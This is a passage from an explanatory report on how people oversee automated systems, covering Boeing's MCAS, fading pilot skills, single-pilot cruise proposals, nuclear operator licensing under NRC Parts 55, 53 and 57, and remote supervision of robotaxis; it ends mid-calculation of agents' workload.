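The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the wings at a steep angle to the air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser.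 But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset MCAS.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots of the previous 737 model kept their type rating and moved to the MAX after a short computer-based course, with no simulator session. Boeing reasoned that they didn't need to know about MCAS because they already knew the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the electric motor that moves it. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within about four seconds.

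The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser moving by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to diagnose at once. The movement also did not look like the runaway they had trained for, because it stopped whenever they used the trim switches. According to a 2020 congressional report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

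A skilled crew could still overcome MCAS without having heard of it. The evening before the Lion Air crash, other pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and their report of the problem left out the most important details. Boeing had no good reason to count on crews to overcome the fault.

The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had warned airlines about the fault, and they did switch off the motor. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the crew to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA accepted its role but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew handled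 the aircraft. Boeing's written warning had taught the pilots some of what they needed to know about the system, but it gave them no practice in using that knowledge.

Before the MAX returned to service in the United States, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors and activate only once per event, and required pilots to train in a simulator. Other aircraft also have problems with alerts, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to bring the alerting systems of large aircraft already certified as close as possible to current standards.

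### Which skills fade

Accidents can't show how common a weakness is among pilots who never crash. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The experiment built on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. Airline pilots fly regularly, so Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same pattern appears when pilots lose practice because of automation rather than time away from flying.

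To test hand control, the researchers had each pilot fly parts of an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with less and less automation. At the lowest level, the pilot had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. To test mental tracking, they took away the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. They also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally signal them. A second pilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

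| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding course on arrival, by hand without the flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding altitude on arrival, by hand without the flight director | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Holding speed in a missed approach, by hand without the flight director | 12 of 32 assignments |
| Identifying the missed approach point without the computer | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published missed approach heading without the computer | 6 of 16 pilots |
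| Faulty altimeter: straying from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
| False airspeed: slowing until the stall warning | 15 of 16 pilots |

The 16 pilots still flew well by hand, except for speed control in the busy missed approach, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. They still knew how to work the equipment and could tune the beacons, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

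The false-airspeed test resembles the start of the Air France accident. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 14 correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, a pilot can pass every check and still be unprepared for an unfamiliar fault.

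About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the false-airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the computer is doing, for example by estimating for themselves where to begin the descent. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers can't establish it, since less able navigators may also be less attentive. The study also didn't measure the pilots' skills earlier in their careers, so it shows which skills were weak when tested but not whether automation eroded them.

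Later evidence is less reassuring about hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on an approach flown by hand without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots kept to the path, and this can worsen long before the deviations become dangerous.

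The skills that fade fastest are therefore the ones a pilot needs in order to supervise: knowing where the aircraft is, noticing that an instrument is wrong and working out which instrument to trust. More hand-flying alone would leave much of the problem unaddressed, particularly if pilots kept the flight director on.

### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of aircraft designed for "extended minimum-crew operations". Both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept.

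The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems could support that pilot and detect incapacitation. Airbus says pilots would get a better balance of work and rest. The idea extends an existing practice in which one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The financial benefit is less certain. Airlines might save the salary of the third pilot whom some long flights carry so that the others can rest. But in the EASA-commissioned *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no such saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours.

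Rutten and colleagues drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the version they tested, one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes, including 15 minutes to recover from sleep, while the other flew alone. They concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

One reason is that a lone pilot has nobody to check decisions with. In one simulator run, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Incapacitation is also hard to detect. A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice it, and the sensors that the team reviewed were less reliable than a colleague, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated. Toilet breaks are a problem too, because healthy pilots average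 little more than two hours between visits, which is shorter than the shift.

Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, according to the research they reviewed. Their own experiment found no effect on crews' performance, but it had few participants. In another experiment, most pilots found it hard to wait for the recovery period to end when something had gone wrong, and several called a fixed period unrealistic. On Flight 447, less than four and a half minutes passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact. A sleeping colleague would be of little use in an emergency that fast, and the captain's experience suggests that even a prompt return may not be enough.

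EASA accepted the conclusion but limited it to current cockpit designs. The researchers found that equal safety had not been demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than that the change would be dangerous, and manufacturers had not given them details of all their planned systems. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that can reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove its benefits with two pilots on board before anyone considers removing one. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

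Pilots' unions object to the goal of smaller crews as well as the timing. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for the loss of one. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions, compares the second pilot to a second engine. The comparison is imperfect, because two pilots can share a misunderstanding, as they did on Flight 447, but a second pilot does provide a backup when the other is ill or asleep. The American union ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues under the new "Smart Cockpits" label. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft.

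Both sides can cite fatigue, because a pilot who nods off needs an awake colleague in the next seat but might have been less tired after two hours in a bed. In an ECA survey of 7,200 European pilots, about 77% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks (AVweb, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026). Pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

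In September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, and said it would rescind the existing ones. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure what a second would have added. The FAA also found that some pilots had trained in devices the exemptions did not allow, and that examiners had conducted improper checks and sometimes falsified records. Some of the pilots flying alone therefore held endorsements that were poor evidence of their skill.

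## Reactor operators: matching the licence to what the plant needs from people

A qualification is good evidence of skill only if the test behind it covers what the job demands. Nuclear regulators try to ensure this by identifying the operator's tasks first and basing the training and examinations on them. By the same reasoning, the newest American rules include a less demanding licence for people who run plants that can stay safe without human action.

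Reactors are hard to supervise partly because shutting one down doesn't stop it producing heat. Automatic systems can end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. In a large reactor, that is enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. At most existing plants, operators may have to keep water flowing long after a shutdown, and start pumps or move valves themselves if the automatic systems fail.

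### Earning and keeping a licence

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may work a reactor's controls, with narrow exceptions such as trainees working beside a licensed operator. eCFR's *Part 55* (1987), in the online federal regulations, sets out the requirements for existing plants. An operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. Each licence covers only the plant it names, so it is narrower than a pilot's type rating.

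Part 55 itself requires no degree or minimum years of experience. The applicant needs a medical examination and certification from an employer that it needs another operator and that the applicant has completed its training. The applicant must also have taken at least five significant control actions that changed the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator. The simulator must model the plant's own control room and most recent fuel load.

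The written examination draws on 14 topics, from reactor physics to how safety systems fail. Senior operators can be asked about seven more, including how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure. In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and then usually work in a simulator, where they interpret alarms, control the reactor in normal and emergency conditions, and show that they can work in a team. Together, the two tests cover domain expertise, system knowledge and some oversight skill.

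Operators then have to stay in practice. They must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or spend 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. They take an operating test every year and follow a requalification programme, lasting up to two years, that includes another written examination. The standard programme lists 27 control actions and plant events, including a loss of coolant, a failed instrument and a malfunctioning automatic control system. Operators must practise 12 of the 27 every year. A plant may replace the list with its own NRC-approved programme.

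### Three Mile Island

The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also held NRC licences. Early that morning, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

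Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. But the operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and concluded that there was too much water. Their training had stressed that this tank must never fill, so they cut back the flow from the pumps. The level was misleading because the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and the core was losing water. About half of the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

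The automatic response was right and the operators overrode it. Yet the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. Their training simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, the combination that confused the operators. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake after a relief valve stuck open. That reactor was at low power and its core was not damaged, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

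After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise training standards and share operating experience. The NRC required plants to have an engineering adviser on each shift. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the cause. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to write rules on training, simulators and requalification, and the current Part 55 followed in 1987.

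### From safety functions to training

Part 55 describes a "systems approach to training" with five steps. The plant analyses the jobs, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs and teaches a course around them, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the course according to how they later perform at work.

Suppose a plant removes heat after a shutdown by pumping water into its steam generators, and the backup pumps should start automatically. Analysts ask what the operator must do if they fail to start. She has to notice that no water is flowing, start a pump from the control room and confirm that water is reaching the steam generators. She needs to know which gauge measures the flow and which light shows only that the pump has received a signal. Trainers turn the task into an objective, such as restoring the flow within a set time, and have operators practise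 it in the simulator. The examination draws on the same objectives.

This approach makes a course less likely to fill up with theory that operators never use, or to leave out a task the plant depends on. But it covers only tasks that analysts thought of. An analyst who assumed that the pressuriser level always showed how much water was in the system would have trained operators to make the same mistake that operators made at Three Mile Island. The last of the five steps offers some protection if the plant also learns from incidents elsewhere.

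### Part 53 and the self-reliant plant

Sometimes the analysis may show that safety requires no action from the operator. Power Magazine reports that many designs for microreactors (very small reactors) rely on gravity and natural convection for cooling and need little or no human action when something goes wrong.

The NRC wrote a new set of rules, Part 53, that can accommodate such plants. The commission affirmed the final version on 25 March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*), and it took effect on 29 April as an optional alternative to the existing rules (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). A July 2026 proposal would amend Part 53, among other rules (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and another proposal, planned for June, would affect Part 55 (Health Physics Society, 2026,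 *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments*).

The final text, in eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can limit the consequences of an accident without human help. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To put a plant in the self-reliant class, the NRC must find that its design meets five criteria:

1. The plant meets the safety limits without counting on human action.
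2. The risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how bad they would be, reaches the same result.
3. The analysis that assigns each safety function to people, automation or physical features shows that no required function depends on a person.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures cannot credibly make manual operation necessary.
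5. No important human action is needed to provide defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection that compensate for uncertainty.

The fourth criterion covers what went wrong at Three Mile Island. Even if a plant would be safe with nobody in the control room, it doesn't qualify if someone there could credibly disable its safety features by mistake. In a plant that meets the criteria, safety doesn't depend on the operator's detection rate or false override rate.

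People who run self-reliant plants are "generally licensed reactor operators". The rule itself grants a licence, subject to conditions, to anyone employed in a position that may involve working the controls, so operators do not apply to the NRC individually. Their employer trains and examines them, and reports their names to the NRC every year.

| | Part 55 | Part 53, interaction-dependent plant | Part 53, self-reliant plant |
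|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | NRC licenses each person for six years | NRC licenses each person for six years | General licence comes with the job |
| Initial examination | NRC approves the examination, or sets it | NRC approves the programme and each examination | NRC approves the programme and may attend; the employer examines |
| Staying in practice | Minimum number of shifts each quarter | Employer's programme, approved by the NRC | Employer's programme, approved by the NRC |

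These operators must still be able to interpret plant data, evaluate an emergency, shut the reactor down, send staff where they are needed and carry out their part of the emergency plan. Their training must follow the same five-step approach and include working the controls of the plant or a simulator. The employer has to keep enough of them on duty to monitor every fuelled reactor continuously.

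Both classes of plant must also arrange for someone with engineering expertise to help operators in situations that their procedures and training don't cover. Part 53 requires instruments that directly show whether relief valves are open or closed.

The qualification therefore depends on what the person must do to keep the plant safe. A plant with a small hazard may need a more specialised operator than a plant with a large one, if physical features control the large hazard more reliably. Part 53 also partly addresses Bainbridge's complaint that designers give people an impossible monitoring task, because the designer must either show that the plant doesn't need the person's intervention or accept the need to prepare people to intervene.

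### If the designer is wrong

A company has less individual licensing to do if its plant counts as self-reliant, so it has a reason to be optimistic about what the plant can do alone. Much of the evidence also comes from the company's own analysis. Campbell notes that risk assessment is central to Part 53 but mostly plays a supporting role under the older rules, and that applicants propose their own risk measures. A risk assessment can include only the failures that the analysts thought of, and a new type of reactor has little operating history to correct it.

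An error would be especially serious because it would also affect the training. If a self-reliant plant unexpectedly needed someone to restore cooling by hand, the operator might never have practised it, because the task analysis would not have included it. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it left MCAS out of pilots' training.

Part 53 has several safeguards against this. The NRC must judge the claim of self-reliance when it licenses the plant, and the owner must then ensure that the design still meets the criteria. The fifth criterion covers uncertainty in the analysis as well as known failures, although its wording is open to interpretation. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, welcomed its "flexible language" on defence in depth and operator actions. Operators must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work, but a shutdown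 does not remove the remaining heat, so this is little help if the designer was wrong about the cooling.

These safeguards depend heavily on how well the NRC can check a designer's claims. In October 2026, the agency finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors authorised by the energy and defence departments. Critics feared the rule would weaken independent review. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC replies that nothing in the rule allows it to "forego an independent review" and that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before.

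That reply shows that the NRC has a duty, but not that it has the capacity to carry it out. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that a rule published in November 2026 would limit the NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to reviews required by statute and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The first self-reliant plants should easily meet that description, but later ones of a similar design might not.

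### AI and remote operation

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for artificial intelligence describes four levels of use. At the first two, a machine assists or augments human decisions. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have worked on the lower levels. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), Dave, Nguyen and Vilim connected a diagnostic tool based on physical models to a large language model, which explained the tool's findings and answered questions about them. They demonstrated the combined system on a molten salt facility, but such a demonstration can't show whether operators would diagnose faults better with the explanations or notice when one was wrong. An assistant that presented an inference as a measurement could mislead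 a crew much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's 2026 rules cover the higher levels through general requirements for automation. Part 53 defines automation as any device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function or task, which includes AI without naming it. An applicant who wanted AI to perform a safety function would have to identify that function and include the system's possible failures in the safety analysis. This would probably be difficult for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because its designers may not know all the ways it can fail. It would be easier to let AI run the plant in normal conditions and rely on simpler physical features for safety.

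Part 53 already allows a machine to make some operating decisions. In "load following", a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand. A licensed operator, an automated control system or a protection system must be able to block any demand that would endanger the plant. The usual requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant during power changes does not apply to load following.

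Another proposed rule, Part 57, would extend this approach to microreactors. The NRC (2026) published it on 1 May, and a presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November 2026. According to NRC material, it would allow remote and autonomous operation and adjust operators' qualifications to their smaller role. Like Part 53, it provides for generally licensed operators and has separate licensing rules for plants that depend on their operators (section list in Federal Register, 2026). Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

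In comments published by the California Attorney General, state attorneys general object that Part 57 would offer "few objective benchmarks" for judging whether a design is safe enough. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* accepts that small, low-risk reactors may not need the rules written for large ones, but says the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation are critical to whether the proposal works.

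Those assumptions matter more when one person oversees many reactors. If each reactor really needs nothing from the operator, the number of reactors hardly affects safety. But reactors of the same design share its flaws, so an earthquake or a software fault could leave several needing the operator at once.

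## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles

Robotaxi companies already have one person look after dozens of vehicles, as the proposed microreactor rule would allow for reactors. Developers initially put an operator in the driver's seat of each test car. A fatal crash in 2018 showed that this operator could be a weak safeguard.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to oversee the system, watch the road, take control in an emergency and log unusual events on a tablet.

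According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its limits allowed, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It waited one second, then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

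Uber relied on the operator to cover this gap, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the force of the impact.

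On paper, the operator was well prepared. She held a driving licence, had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes, and had covered the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. She could also take over when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

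That earlier takeover was a handover, but to prevent the crash the operator had to detect an error, with no warning until it was too late. Ordinary driving skill doesn't prepare people for this, because drivers who look away soon drift out of the lane, which keeps most of them watching the road. The operator had no such feedback. On the same road 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and nothing had happened.

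The operator was watching television at work, which is misconduct, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The crash is therefore a poor example of vigilance decline, which also affects people who are trying to pay attention. But Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

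Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, varying the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, a second automated system would probably have been a better safeguard here than a more skilled operator.

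### Remote driving and remote advice

When nobody is in the car, someone elsewhere can either drive it or guide its driving system. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. The draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024) from Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport treats this person as the legal driver. Remote drivers would have to work in Germany, complete training, and have held a suitable European licence for at least three years.

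Some research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay in the connection to the vehicle can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in that time. A remote driver also has to watch one vehicle continuously, so remote driving saves little labour while the vehicle is moving.

With remote advice, the automated system keeps driving and a person responds to its requests for guidance. Most of what the public knows about this job comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. In a letter published with Interiano's, the robotaxi developer Motional describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops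 and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The system checks whether the manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out.

A remote adviser can tolerate more delay than a remote driver, but she joins each situation after it has begun and has only the car's sensors to go by. She must quickly work out what is happening and which traffic rule applies. She also needs to know what the car will do with her answer.

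Remote supervision has one large advantage over the operator's job in Tempe, because the car refers only the cases in which its software has low confidence. A person is most likely to improve on the machine in these cases, as with the scans that a radiologist's tool flags.

The companies also say that their systems will reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions this, citing an incident that the NTSB investigated. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject advice that contradicts its sensors, but if it asks for help because its sensor data is unclear, it may have nothing to check the answer against, which would leave the remote agent as the last safeguard.

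### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021, if each has a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). The Road Traffic Act defines the supervisor as a natural person (a human being, not a company) who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres.

When a vehicle can't continue within its normal rules, perhaps because a lorry is blocking the lane, it proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor assesses the manoeuvre and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle indicates this is necessary and respond to its fault reports.

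If something goes wrong, the vehicle puts itself in a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping in the safest place it can reach. The supervisor then contacts the passengers. Before letting the vehicle continue, the supervisor must find out and record why it stopped and whether it needed to. If a defect caused the stop, someone must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the supervisor has to get it off the road immediately and investigate afterwards.

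These duties mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the job is largely handover and advice. A German supervisor could have done nothing about a car like the one in Tempe, which gave no useful signal. The law relies on the approval process to keep such vehicles off the road. For test vehicles, which have not been through that process, it requires a supervisor on site to monitor them constantly.

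The qualifications are in section 14 of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance usually called the AFGBV. It is much more specific than the EU AI Act's general requirement that overseers be competent. A supervisor needs:

1. a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
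2. training by the manufacturer on the vehicle concerned;
3. a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
4. a record that shows reliability, including a certificate of conduct and no more than three penalty points.

The driving licence certifies some domain expertise, and the manufacturer's training provides system knowledge. Nothing on the list directly tests oversight skill.

The ordinance's rules for assistants come closer to testing it. With the owner's consent, the supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical examination that includes simulated malfunctions. Those who release manoeuvres also need the right driving licence. On the most natural reading of the text, neither the annual training nor the practical examination applies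 to the supervisor.

### The dispute over the degree

Germany's Federal Council, which represents the states, asked for changes to the draft ordinance in May 2022. JD Supra (2022), a legal news site, reported that one change would drop the engineering degree requirement for supervisors who had relevant experience and regular training. In the final ordinance, only assistants can qualify this way. As last amended in May 2026, it still requires supervisors to have a degree or technician's certificate.

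Industry wants the requirements loosened further. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that a general degree is poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. It says that requiring a degree excludes capable people and burdens companies without measurably improving safety. Bitkom also wants a company to be able to serve as technical supervisor and divide the duties among its staff, as under British plans for driverless vehicles.

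Bitkom is probably right that the degree has little bearing on the most common part of the job. Nothing in an aerospace course helps someone decide whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a lorry. But Bitkom's complaint that operational support staff need formal degrees seems overstated, since the ordinance already lets assistants without a degree release manoeuvres. Section 14 also sets no limit on how many assistants or vehicles a supervisor may have.

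Two reasons favor keeping the degree requirement for the person in charge. That person must decide why a vehicle stopped and whether it is fit to continue, which may require distinguishing a failing sensor from a harmless software fault. Companies under pressure to return cars to service might also find it harder to overrule an engineer. However, an apprenticeship in vehicle electronics might teach fault diagnosis equally well, and a practical examination would test that skill directly.

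The requirement for a natural person has a different justification. If a company holds the role, each employee may assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem, as could happen with the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. A named individual's responsibility is harder to overlook. But one person can't supervise a large fleet around the clock, and a supervisor who is legally responsible for dozens of assistants' decisions may have little control over them. Germany could let companies hold the role but require every shift to have a named person with authority to stop vehicles.

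Experience can't yet settle the matter. Bitkom itself reports that Germany has been slow to move from testing to regular operation.

### What American companies have disclosed

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company sets its own. The five companies below differ mainly in their screening and training, and only Waymo has staff abroad.

| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | Screening or training described |
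|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Five years' driving history; coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised training |
| Nuro | United States | US | Clean driving record, regular drug tests, qualification programme |
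| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or local | Driving and criminal records, drug tests, colour vision and spatial recognition |

None of the five companies says it requires an engineering degree, although May Mobility strongly prefers candidates with one in a related field. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked.

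Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing in February that the company uses remote staff in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). About half of Waymo's remote agents work there, according to Futurism. Senator Markey's office objects that these agents are far from the cars and lack US driving licences.

Distance is a weaker objection to using agents abroad than licensing. Waymo reported an average delay of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes advice dangerous. Licensing matters because traffic rules differ between countries, and an agent may have to apply an American rule within seconds. Waymo could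 teach those rules without requiring a US licence, but it would need to test that its agents had learnt them. The school bus incident doesn't settle whether a US licence is needed, since Markey's office could not say whether that agent held one.

The companies also differ on remote driving. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo denies using remote driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. A Tesla agent who takes control therefore needs driving skills that an Aurora agent would never use.

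The job can also change quickly. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share has since fallen to about 6% as the cars learnt to get round them. Agents now handle a different and probably stranger set of cases, much as Bainbridge's operators handled whatever the designers could not automate. A training course based on the 2022 cases would no longer prepare agents for the work they do.

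All seven companies refused to say how often their cars request help from remote agents. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell how busy the agents are or how much safety depends on them.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Waymo's published figures rule out routine remote driving of its cars. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, so even if they never paused, they could give each ride less than 1.8 minutes of attention on average. Such brief help can still matter, since an agent can give a dangerous answer about a school bus in a few seconds.

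To calculate the workload, let *N* be the number of vehicles in service, *r* the requests each makes per hour and *m* the minutes an agent spends on each request. The average number of busy agents is

A = N × r × m / 60

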